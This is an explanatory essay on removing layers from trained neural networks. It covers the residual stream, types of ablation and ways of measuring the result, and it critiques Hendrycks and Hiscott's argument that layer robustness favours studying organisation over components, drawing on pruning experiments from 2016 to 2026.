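# Removing layers from neural networks: what surviving behaviour shows about components and organisation

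## What does it mean to remove a layer?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Most large networks are deep, meaning that the input passes through a long series of steps called layers, each with its own weights. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next.

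Removing a layer from a trained neural network often doesn't ruin its output, though removing a step from a long calculation normally would. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from a range of language models and found that, away from the first and last few layers, most of the models' top predictions stayed the same. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took results of this kind as a reason to study how a network is organised before studying its components. Whether that follows depends partly on what "removing" a layer involves and on what counts as the network still working.

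### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then changes that list layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which works on each position by itself. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 such layers. In GPT-2 and Llama models, the MLP runs after the attention part and receives its result, while in the Pythia models both run in parallel on the same input.

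Papers differ in what they call a "layer". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) counts the attention part and the MLP as separate layers, so an ablated "layer" in its experiments is only half of what Lad and colleagues delete.

What makes removal possible at all is the skip connection, a route that carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged. The layer computes something from the input and adds it on:

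x_next = x + f(x)

The x is the list of numbers going in, and f(x) is the layer's own contribution. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced this rule for image classifiers. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describe it as a fundamental design element of large language models. Applying the rule over and over gives a sum:

x_final = embedding + f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L

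Each f is what one layer added to the sum, computed from the sum as it stood when that layer ran. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing. Layers read from it and add to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

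An example with a single number in place of the list shows what a deletion does. Suppose the stream holds 10 and three layers add 1, 2 and 1. The stream goes from 10 to 11, then to 13, then to 14. Now delete layer 2. Its skip connection still carries the 11 forward, so layer 3 receives 11 instead of 13. If layer 3 adds 1 as before, the stream ends at 12, and the loss is exactly the 2 that layer 2 used to add. But layer 3 computes its contribution from what it receives, and f(11) need not equal f(13). It might add 3, in which case the stream ends at 14 and the output shows no trace of the deletion. It might subtract 4. A deletion therefore takes one term out of the sum and also changes the input of every layer that comes later. (Real transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step the example leaves out.)

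In a plain chain without skip connections, the rule is x_next = f(x), so each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Nothing in training pushes neighbouring layers to use the same format. Layer 1 might turn 10 into 250, and layer 2 might turn 250 into 0.4, so that layer 3 only ever receives numbers between 0 and 1 during training. If layer 2 is deleted, layer 3 receives 250, a kind of input it was never trained on. In the residual version, layer 3 receives 11, which is at worst an unusual value of a quantity it always receives.

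Some recent models no longer follow the simple rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters that carry several parallel streams and mix them at every layer. Their update has the form

X_next = BX + C f(AX)

where X holds all the streams, A combines them into one input for the layer, C spreads the layer's output back over them, and B mixes the streams with one another. Take f away and what remains is BX, not X, so an experimenter has to decide whether the mixing belongs to the layer. A design called Attention Residuals, from the developers of the Kimi models, raises a similar problem. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets it out, each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, where the ordinary stream has a plain sum. Striking a layer from that average raises the weights of all the others. Setting its output to zero leaves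 it a share of the average with nothing in it. These are different interventions, and in the ordinary stream they coincide.

*Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai et al., 2026) observes that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream. Most layer-removal experiments make the same assumption, and the models they usually test (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen) each have only one.

### Ways of disabling a layer

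In an ablation, researchers disable part of a trained network to see what changes. With a single stream, deleting a layer has the same effect as setting its contribution to zero, because x + 0 = x. *Beyond Importance* (2026) notes the same equivalence for an attention part or an MLP taken alone. Experimenters also replace a layer's contribution with values other than zero, and several other interventions are called removal or closely resemble it.

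| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, or layer removal | Sets the layer's contribution to zero during a run | Can the rest of the network, as trained, run without this layer? |
| Mean ablation | Substitutes the layer's average contribution over many inputs | How much depends on what the layer adds for this input in particular? |
| Resample ablation | Substitutes the layer's contribution on a different input | What happens when the layer supplies realistic but wrong information? |
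| Depth pruning | Deletes layers for good | How much smaller and faster can the model get, and at what loss? |
| Swap | Runs two layers in the opposite order | Does the order of these layers matter? |
| Removal with repair | Deletes layers, then trains or corrects what is left | Can the remaining layers learn to do without them? |

The choice between zero, mean and resample ablation can change the result a great deal. In the earlier example, if layer 2 adds 1, 2 or 6 equally often over many inputs, it adds 3 on average. Zero ablation then gives layer 3 an input of 11, and mean ablation gives it 14. Resample ablation gives it 12, 13 or 17, depending on the draw, so the experimenter runs the network many times and averages the results. McGrath and colleagues stress that averaging the effects differs from inserting the average. They think resampling is probably the most principled choice because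 it inserts only values that the layer really produces. In this example, layer 2 never produces the 0 or 3 that the other two methods insert.

Zero is the most criticised replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary because nothing in training makes zero a component's neutral state. All later parts of the model read from the same stream, so a zero can give them inputs unlike any they met in training, even if they are unrelated to the component being tested. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation for why a stripped-down model had to keep more of its components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros instead of averages.

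*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do harm: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false or incoherent information. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the component mattered. To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences. In one of this kind, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, whom the model should name as "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant caused only 11.1 percent of the damage that zero caused, 33.0 percent of the damage from the mean and 17.7 percent of the damage from resampling. This suggests that most of the damage from zero ablation on this task was spoofing.

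Survival under plain deletion is therefore stronger evidence than damage. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can beat the best constant, when the measure is closeness to the intact model's predictions. So if a model does well with a layer set to zero, it would do at least as well with the best constant, and by that measure the rest of the network could work without the layer's information about the input. If the model does badly, the layer may have carried something important, or the zero may have disrupted later layers.

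Replacing components with zeros can do less damage than replacing them with means or resampled values. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a small set of components and replaced everything else. The model's top prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. The paper's explanation is that much of what a model writes into the stream lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything outside the chosen set removes those contributions too, so the top prediction can survive partly because they are gone.

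Swaps and substitutions test something different because they leave no position in the stack empty. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) distinguishes interchange, in which two layers trade places to test whether order matters and both still run, from replacement, in which a copy of one layer's weights overwrites another layer to test whether the first can do the second's job. Garcia treats deletion as a third test and finds that the three can identify different layers as dispensable, so a claim that a layer is "redundant" is incomplete unless the test is specified.

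If a model fails right after losing a layer and recovers after further training, the recovery shows what the remaining weights can learn to do. It doesn't show that the original network already performed the same function in more than one place. This difference matters to anyone drawing conclusions about how the original network worked, but not to engineers who just want a smaller model.

### Yardsticks for what survives

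An experimenter can compare the altered model with the world or with the intact model, and the two comparisons can come apart.

Perplexity measures a model's predictions against an external standard, the actual text. The experimenter runs the model over a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Garcia uses perplexity to score deletions on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right, also uses an external standard, the correct answers. It has to be compared with chance, because a model that has lost the ability entirely still scores about 25 percent on a test with four options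 per question.

KL divergence compares with the intact model. If p(v) is the probability that the intact model gives to token v, and q(v) the probability after the ablation, then at one position in the text

KL = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Researchers then average over positions. The result is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part. Top-token agreement is cruder: it is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, works with its complement, the flip rate.

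Suppose that, for the text "The cat lay down on the", the intact model gives "mat" 90 percent, "sofa" 6 and "floor" 4, and that a deletion changes these to 40, 35 and 25. Both models rank "mat" first, so top-token agreement is perfect. But the KL divergence is about 0.55, and anyone sampling from the models would notice that "mat" now appears four times in ten instead of nine. The opposite can also happen. If two tokens have probabilities of 51 and 49 percent and a deletion reverses them, the top token changes while the KL divergence is below 0.001. Perplexity can improve as a model drifts from the original. If the next word in the text is actually "sofa", the altered model does better because it gave that word 35 percent, compared with the intact model's 6.

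Felicio compared these measures across 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models, some of them with layers removed. For one model on one text, KL divergence ranks the copies in almost the same order as the flip rate, the share of top tokens that changed. It misordered only 0.2 percent of pairs whose flip rates differed by at least a tenth. Across different models and texts the error rose to 10.8 percent, mainly because KL is an average, and on some texts a few tokens account for most of it. The same KL divergence in two papers, say 0.1, may therefore reflect quite different amounts of changed behaviour. For comparisons across models and texts, Felicio recommends total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or 0.5 in the "mat" example), which misordered 1.3 percent of pairs.

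Closeness to the intact model is a different measure from quality. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found compressed models whose benchmark accuracy hardly changed although many individual answers did, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Felicio reports that two methods of deleting individual weights moved Google's Gemma-3-4B equally far from the original on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a KL divergence of 0.10 and nearly the same flip rate. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

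## Why would surviving layer removal favour organisation over components?

The argument comes from *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding the neurons and circuits behind a given task. A circuit is a small set of connected components that together do an identifiable job. The essay responded to two events in spring 2025. In March, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a network's activity through a few active units, each ideally standing for one concept. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more mechanistic research and predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

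Most of the essay's case against this research rests on other grounds, such as the disappointing record of earlier techniques. Layer removal comes in near the end, in support of an alternative: start from a network's higher-level characteristics and work down. Because models largely keep their overall behaviour without entire layers, Hendrycks and Hiscott write, "individual components in isolation offer far fewer insights than the organization between them". They name no experiment and give the inference in one sentence. Filled out as charitably as possible, it runs like this:

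1. A trained model often keeps most of its behaviour when an experimenter removes a whole layer, with every neuron and attention head in it.
2. If the behaviour survives without a layer, the behaviour did not need that layer.
3. This is true of most layers, taken one at a time.
4. A component that the behaviour does not need offers little insight into the behaviour when studied in isolation. *(Here the argument steps from "not needed" to "not informative".)*
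5. Something in the network still produces the behaviour, and what stays constant across all these removals is the organisation of the components.
6. So organisation offers more insight than components in isolation, and interpretability should begin there.

Experiments can test premises 1 and 3, and premise 2 is close to a definition, at least for a stated test. Premise 4 needs a defence, and the best one available is a rule that the essay quotes from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann: "Operate at the level of most invariances". If a model gives the same answer whichever one of twenty layers is missing, an explanation that mentions layer 12 includes a detail that made no difference. Read this way, premise 4 is a somewhat persuasive claim about what makes a good explanation.

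The essay's comparisons also favour organisation over components. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Removing one molecule from a storm wouldn't change the forecast. But nitrogen molecules are interchangeable, while each layer of a network has its own weights and may do something that no other layer does. Meteorologists also have no choice, since nobody could measure every molecule. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers sceptics in general without naming the essay, and points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. Researchers therefore can't justify ignoring a network's parts by saying they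 are inaccessible.

The argument is also in tension with another in the same essay. Hendrycks and Hiscott distrust short explanations of large models because compression loses edge cases, where risks often arise. A model with a layer removed is compressed too, so it could keep "largely" the same behaviour and lose exactly those cases. By the essay's own standard, premise 1 therefore needs a stricter test than average performance.

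### Representation engineering

The essay's alternative is representation engineering, which Zou, Phan, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced as a field in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Its unit of analysis is the representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons that stands for something, such as honesty or risk.

To find such a pattern, the experimenter gives the model texts that differ in the concept of interest, records the activity they produce, and fits a simple linear model to the recordings. This yields a direction in the space of possible activity. The experimenter can then read the concept from how far new activity points along that direction, and control the model by adding the direction to its activity during a run or subtracting it.

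In one experiment, Zou and colleagues gave a model the openings of more than 100 well-known quotations, and it completed over 90 percent of them word for word. When they subtracted a direction for memorisation, exact completions fell substantially. Adding the direction had little effect, as did using a shuffled version of it. The model's accuracy at dating historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 percent, so the intervention had not simply damaged its knowledge. The researchers did not have to work out which neurons did the memorising, but the choice of layer still mattered. In several experiments, they used a small set of validation examples to choose which layer to read from.

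The 2023 paper already appeals to layer removal and, unlike the essay, cites evidence. Zou and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Andreas Veit and others, who found that image classifiers with skip connections tolerate the loss of entire layers. They also cite similar results in language models, including the Hydra effect paper by McGrath and colleagues. They call these findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition". This is a stronger claim than "far fewer insights", but it applies only to accounts that rely on circuits alone, not to those that rely on them heavily.

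They also supply a link that the essay leaves out. On their reading, networks with skip connections work by iterative refinement, in which each layer slightly improves a shared estimate rather than finishing a separate job. If networks do work this way, premise 4 becomes much easier to accept, because a single layer makes one small correction among many. But the argument then depends mostly on iterative refinement. Surviving layer removal is one piece of evidence for it, and networks organised in other ways could also survive the removal.

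In the earlier paper, Zou and colleagues are also more conciliatory about research priorities. They want "staircases" between the bottom and top levels, and conclude that both kinds of research should continue. By 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted to scale down mechanistic research and plan on the assumption that it would fail.

### Two views of the brain

Zou and colleagues take their contrast between circuits and representations from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view explains thinking by specific neurons and the connections between them. It is named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the nerve pathways behind them. Suppose a monkey watches a field of moving dots and looks left or right to report which way most of them are going. A Sherringtonian would explain the choice by tracing the signal from neurons that respond to motion to neurons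 that add up the evidence until the total crosses a threshold and the eyes move.

A Hopfieldian, named after the physicist John Hopfield, describes the activity of the whole population of neurons as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the monkey's decision as a path through that space. It hardly matters which neurons the experimenter recorded, because another sample from the same population would give much the same path.

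Hopfieldians accept that neurons and their wiring produce the space, but place them one level down in the explanation. For example, a window broke because a fast ball hit brittle glass. The glass's molecular structure answers a further question, which is why the glass was brittle. Zou and colleagues take a similar view of networks. They hold that representations derive from interactions among neurons, but that it isn't necessarily useful to study representations in terms of those interactions.

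Layer removal appeals to a Hopfieldian because, if the particular neurons matter so little, losing a few thousand of them should often leave the path roughly where it was. But neuroscientists have not settled the question for brains. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a conference workshop announcement, lists several things that the Hopfieldian approach had yet to incorporate, including the circuit mechanisms that give rise to representational spaces. The organisers left open whether the two views should merge, one should absorb the other, or both should stay.

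### Which organisation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott don't define "organization", and their argument does better on some meanings than on others.

Taken literally, the organisation "between" components is their order and wiring, or which part feeds which. This is what a Sherringtonian studies, and deleting a layer damages it. Removing layer 12 also removes every route through it, including any that carried information from layer 7 to layer 20. If the behaviour's survival shows that layer 12 was uninformative, it shows the same about those connections. On this meaning, the argument counts against organisation as much as against components.

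The essay more likely means organisation at the level of the population, since it goes on to recommend looking for meaning in patterns across many neurons. The argument is stronger on this reading, because a pattern that many layers contribute to can survive the loss of one. But premise 1 is about a model's outputs, and outputs can stay the same while the pattern behind them changes. A direct test would extract a direction, such as the one for honesty, from the intact model, remove a layer, and then check whether the same direction still tracks honesty and still changes the answers when added. A positive result would support the conclusion far better than a stable benchmark score.

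"Organisation" can also mean regularities of the whole system, like those that temperature and pressure describe in a gas. A forum post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, describes the condition that makes such regularities possible, which physicists call scale separation. An engineer can judge whether a bridge is stable without knowing the local variations in its crystal structure, because these affect the bridge only through large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. Surviving layer removal is weaker evidence of scale separation in a network than it looks, because a layer is a large part of the network. Deleting one layer from a 32-layer model removes a thirty-second of its depth, which is more like taking out a girder than rearranging some crystals. The network may survive because its layers are redundant, just as a bridge may stand without one girder because it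 has spares.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* uses scale separation to defend interpretability, so the idea doesn't clearly favour the field's critics. If deception is a large-scale behaviour, and only a few behaviours of that size are active for any one token, researchers could check for deception without understanding every neuron. The post presents this as a plausible story, not a prediction.

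### Three ways to carry a meaning

Much of premise 4's appeal comes from the thought that a part the model can lose wasn't carrying the meaning. "Carrying" can refer to causing the behaviour, holding the information behind it, or explaining it, and a part can do one of these without doing the others.

Suppose a model answers French questions in French. Layer 5 detects French by its accented letters, layer 9 detects it by common short words, and either layer is enough. The model still answers in French after layer 5 is removed.

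Deleting a layer can leave a behaviour unchanged even when that layer helps cause it. For example, layer 5 might contribute every time in the intact model, yet deleting it has no effect because layer 9 is enough by itself. Deleting a layer only tests whether the behaviour depends on it while all the others are available.

Layer 5 holds the information, since an experimenter could identify the text's language from its output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take from philosophy the distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal signal that does the representing, and its content, the thing it represents. In this model, the content "the text is French" has two vehicles, so it survives when the deletion destroys one of them. Two separate layers each hold all of the information, but someone who saw only the surviving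 behaviour might conclude that it is spread thinly over the whole network.

A researcher who works out how layer 5 detects accents has learned part of how the model recognises French. A component can therefore help explain a behaviour even if the behaviour survives its removal. It can also be necessary without explaining much. Cutting the power stops every program on a computer, but the power supply explains very little about any of them.

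Layer removal tests causal dependence, while premise 4 is about explanation. To use layer removal as support for premise 4, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to show that the model keeps working because the function is spread across many parts, not because one part takes over for another.

### Circuits are already organised

Another reply is that hardly anyone in mechanistic interpretability wants to study components in isolation. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) defines the field's aim as uncovering functional organisation, "the organised activities of their functionally relevant components". Its main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found a circuit for detecting curves that spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Simple filters feed into detectors for line fragments, which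 feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into curve detectors. One of the researchers then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the same design, and its responses closely matched those of the original. The team had discovered an arrangement of neurons, and they could not have learned how the network detects curves by studying any one of those neurons alone.

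Kästner and Crook count distributed representations among the components that a mechanistic explanation may use. Their definition of mechanistic interpretability includes representation engineering, which looks like a rival only because Zou and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability narrowly, as the decomposition of networks into circuits. Kästner and Crook also grant that functions need not match ready-made units such as neurons or layers. They think networks can be decomposed into working parts to varying degrees, and that researchers can find out how far a given network allows this only by trying. Someone who holds this view can accept premises 1 to 3 and conclude only that the layer may be the wrong unit.

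This makes the contrast between components and organisation partly false, but some differences remain. A definition wide enough to cover both programmes doesn't settle which to fund, or whether to start with a pattern and look for its causes or start with the parts and build up. The curve circuit is also an explanation in terms of specific connections, which a Hopfieldian would still place one level down.

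Direct replies to the 2025 essay mostly pass over layer removal. Williams and colleagues respond in a footnote, where they reject the charge that the field is "reductionist". They argue that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms and that researchers need not treat the lowest level as the most real. This answers the charge but does not address premise 4. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post, quotes the layer-removal passage in full and asks why sparse autoencoders and representation engineering can't both be useful, but that question is more about funding than about the inference from layer removal.

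A reader's comment on the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott is more relevant to this question. The commenter had studied a small Llama model trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, and reported that 13 of 15 features specific to that training, all in one layer, had almost no effect on predictions when removed. But three of the five groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is only one small model, but the result fits the claim that studying single units in isolation reveals little. It doesn't fit the division into two camps, because the commenter found the groups with sparse autoencoders, one of the tools the essay dismisses.

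Researchers in the field now concede something close to the essay's worry. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, warns that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that jointly produce the same behaviour. Layer removal can expose such omissions. If a model still performs a task after losing a layer that contains an essential link of the proposed circuit, the circuit may be real, but the model has another way to do the task.

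## How much behaviour survives when layers are removed?

Premises 1 and 3 of the argument can be tested by experiment. Premise 1 is that a model often keeps most of its behaviour without a given layer, and premise 3 is that this is true of most layers when each is removed on its own. Researchers have tested both for a decade, first on image classifiers and later on language models. The results mostly support them, but researchers have meant very different things by "most of its behaviour".

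### Image classifiers in 2016

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), the early study that Zou and colleagues cite, Veit, Wilber and Belongie trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then deleted parts of them without further training. One classifier was a plain chain of 15 layers in the older VGG design. The other was a residual network whose 110 layers form 54 modules, each with a skip connection. A module corresponds to a layer in a transformer.

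Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to 10 percent, which is chance level for ten categories. Deleting one module of the residual network made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution, in which case accuracy fell modestly. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave similar results. Veit and colleagues deliberately trained these networks without stochastic depth, a technique that prepares a network for missing layers by dropping layers at random during training.

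Removing one of VGG's 15 layers takes out a larger share of the network than removing one of the residual network's 54 modules, but this difference can't explain why VGG failed. When Veit and colleagues deleted 10 of the 54 modules at once, chosen at random, the residual network lost nearly a fifth of its modules and still classified about four in five images correctly (an error of about 0.2).

Removing 10 modules still roughly tripled the error, to 0.2 from the 0.064 that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* reported for an intact 110-layer network on the same dataset. The error rose smoothly as more modules were removed.

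Veit and colleagues then shuffled the network by swapping random pairs of modules that handle inputs of the same size. Some later modules now ran before earlier ones, on inputs they had never received in training. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more shuffled.

### One layer at a time in language models

Seven years later, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the single-deletion test on a language model, in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured how well the model predicted held-out text from the Pile, the large mixed collection it was trained on. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any one of the other 31 raised perplexity by an amount they call "nearly imperceptible".

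Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the text, so a stable perplexity doesn't show how many individual predictions changed. Lad and colleagues measured this in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn, then swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, and used a million tokens from the Pile to check how often the altered model's top prediction matched the intact model's. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they report that the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of top predictions.

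That range can't include the first layer. When the first layer was removed or swapped with the second, the models spread their probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect on the Pythia models, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Between the two ends, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' operations give much the same result in either order, but they say more experiments are needed before concluding that.

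With 72 to 95 percent agreement on individual tokens, most longer continuations would still differ from the original model's. A language model writes one token at a time, and a changed token becomes part of the input for everything after it. If each token had an independent 95 percent chance of matching, a 20-token continuation would match throughout about 36 percent of the time. At 72 percent, it would do so about once in 700 attempts. Many of the altered continuations would still be sensible, because there are often several good ways to continue a text.

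The GPT-2 models were more robust than the Pythia models, and Lad and colleagues suspect two reasons. GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which switches off random units during training and probably encourages redundancy. GPT-2 also divides its parameters among more layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B, which is about the same size, has 24, so deleting one layer removes about half as many parameters from GPT-2 XL. The experiments don't separate these two explanations. The difference in layer size is a reason for caution when comparing models by the number of layers they can lose.

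### Skipping, shuffling and running layers side by side

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered runs of consecutive layers at once. The title compares layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes or none. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model. They did not retrain Llama-2-7B for the main experiments, but the standard test procedure for BERT includes some training, so its results reflect a partly repaired network. They scored Llama-2-7B by its median result on five benchmarks, each rescaled so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's score.

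They left the first and last layers alone and changed a stretch in the middle in one of six ways. From least to most harmful, these were:

1. Run the middle layers side by side on the same input, average their outputs, and feed the result back through them, for three passes in all.
2. Run them one after another in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them side by side once.
5. Skip them.
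6. Replace every one of them with a copy of the centre layer.

The first five changes made scores decline gradually as the stretch of layers grew longer, although scores on school maths problems fell much more than those on most other tests. The sixth change quickly reduced the model to guessing. When Sun and colleagues repeated the skipping test on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, skipping the same share of layers had a similar effect at each size. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially when the order of its layers changed.

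Llama-2-7B did better when its middle layers were run in reverse order, which keeps every component, than when some were skipped, which keeps the remaining layers in order. This result is awkward for Hendrycks and Hiscott if "organisation" means the order and wiring of the layers. By their essay's reasoning, the order of the middle layers would then be less informative than the layers themselves.

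The failure with copied layers also suggests that the middle layers do different jobs, as Sun and colleagues conclude, since every position was filled and the connections were intact. But they also found that the repeated copies push the stream away from the values that later layers normally receive, and this shift causes part of the damage. Li and Janson call this kind of harm spoofing, and it would occur even if the missing layers had done nothing important.

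Some of the success of the three-pass version may be simple arithmetic. Averaging the outputs of M layers that all receive x gives

x + ( f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x) ) / M

so one pass adds only 1/M of what the layers would add together. Further passes make up the shortfall. This fits another of their results, that the best number of passes grows roughly in proportion to M. Sun and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that some layers contribute only after others have supplied suitable input, as a painter of wheels might wait for the body of the car. Both could be true.

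### Removing up to half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, wanted to know how many layers a model could lose before it failed, and how much repair would help. They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they looked for the block of n consecutive layers that changed the stream least, measured by the angle between the stream before the block, x, and the stream after it, y:

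d = (1/π) arccos( x·y / (|x| |y|) )

The distance is 0 if x and y point in the same direction and 1/2 if they are perpendicular. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest average distance, usually one in the deeper half of the model, and joined the layers on either side. For the repaired versions, they trained a small set of additional weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text.

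Gromov and colleagues mainly used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. The intact Llama-2-70B answers about 69 percent correctly, and guessing gives 25 percent. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing, unlike the smooth decline in the earlier experiments. The fall came when about 45 to 55 percent of layers had been removed from the Llama-2 models, 35 percent from Mistral 7B, 25 percent from Phi-2 and 20 percent from the Qwen models. A model can therefore score almost as well as the intact version even when removing a few more layers would reduce it to guessing.

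Repair kept MMLU scores slightly higher on the plateau and slightly delayed their fall. It helped more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and most of all in predicting ordinary text. Without repair, the models' loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reached the level of random guessing at about the same point as the MMLU scores did. With repair, the loss rose slowly and steadily through that point, and for Llama-2-70B it was still rising slowly when 80 percent of the layers were gone.

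A repaired Llama-2-70B that has lost 60 percent of its layers still predicts web text fairly well but does no better than chance on MMLU. Estimates of how much behaviour survived would therefore range from most of it, judging by loss alone, to none, judging by MMLU alone. Performance on maths problems and a test of common-sense reasoning had no plateau and fell with any amount of removal.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, deleting the deepest layers except for the very last one. Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell quickly towards guessing as they removed more layers, but after repair the model did about as well as when they had chosen the block carefully. They regard this as strong evidence that repair fixes the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap rather than teaching the model new knowledge, which is plausible given how little training was involved. The repaired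 scores alone would not have shown how badly the cruder deletion had disrupted the original network.

Training a model after removing layers can also make it worse. Sun and colleagues skipped layers of Llama-2-7B, then trained the whole model for one pass over a set of science questions. The training helped if fewer than 30 percent of the layers were missing, but lowered the score beyond that.

### Results from 2026

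These language models all date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. The newest results come from image models and from language models with a different kind of layer.

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, tested transformers that classify images. They ranked the layers by how similar each one's output was to its input, removed the most similar first, and measured accuracy on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The largest model, DINOv2, has 40 layers and classified 86.5 percent of the images correctly when intact. With 10 layers removed and no retraining, it classified about 85 percent correctly, which is 98.4 percent of its original accuracy.

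When Viespoli and Nanni removed the layer they ranked most dispensable from the 12-layer ViT-Base, its accuracy fell 7 points from 80.3 percent. With four layers removed, its accuracy was 3.3 percent. Skip connections therefore allow a network to survive losing a layer, but they don't guarantee it. Depth can't be the whole explanation either, because DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture as ViT-Base but a different training recipe, tolerated about twice as many removals before it collapsed.

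DINOv2 lost less accuracy when 10 whole layers were removed than when only 10 attention parts or only 10 MLPs were. It kept 98.4 percent of its accuracy without the whole layers, 83.7 percent without the attention parts and 89.5 percent without the MLPs. One possible explanation is that each test used its own ranking to choose what to remove, so the three tests may have affected different layers. Another is that the remaining half of a layer, working from inputs it never received in training, may reduce accuracy more than removing the whole layer does.

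Viespoli and Nanni then tested the models on 12 other datasets, including plankton, tree bark and medical images. For each dataset, they trained a new final classifier and kept the remaining layers frozen. This is a mild form of repair, since the new classifier can learn to use whatever the damaged network still produces. With 40 of its 80 attention parts and MLPs removed, DINOv2 kept a median of 98.0 percent of its intact accuracy. But some of the intact models were easy to match because the training was so short. On one set of breast cancer images, the intact DINOv2 put every image in the same class. DINOv3, a newer model trained to imitate a much larger one, was less robust than the others, possibly because it has less capacity to spare.

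Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Experiments on these models usually disable experts within a layer and leave its attention running, which is a milder intervention than removing the layer.

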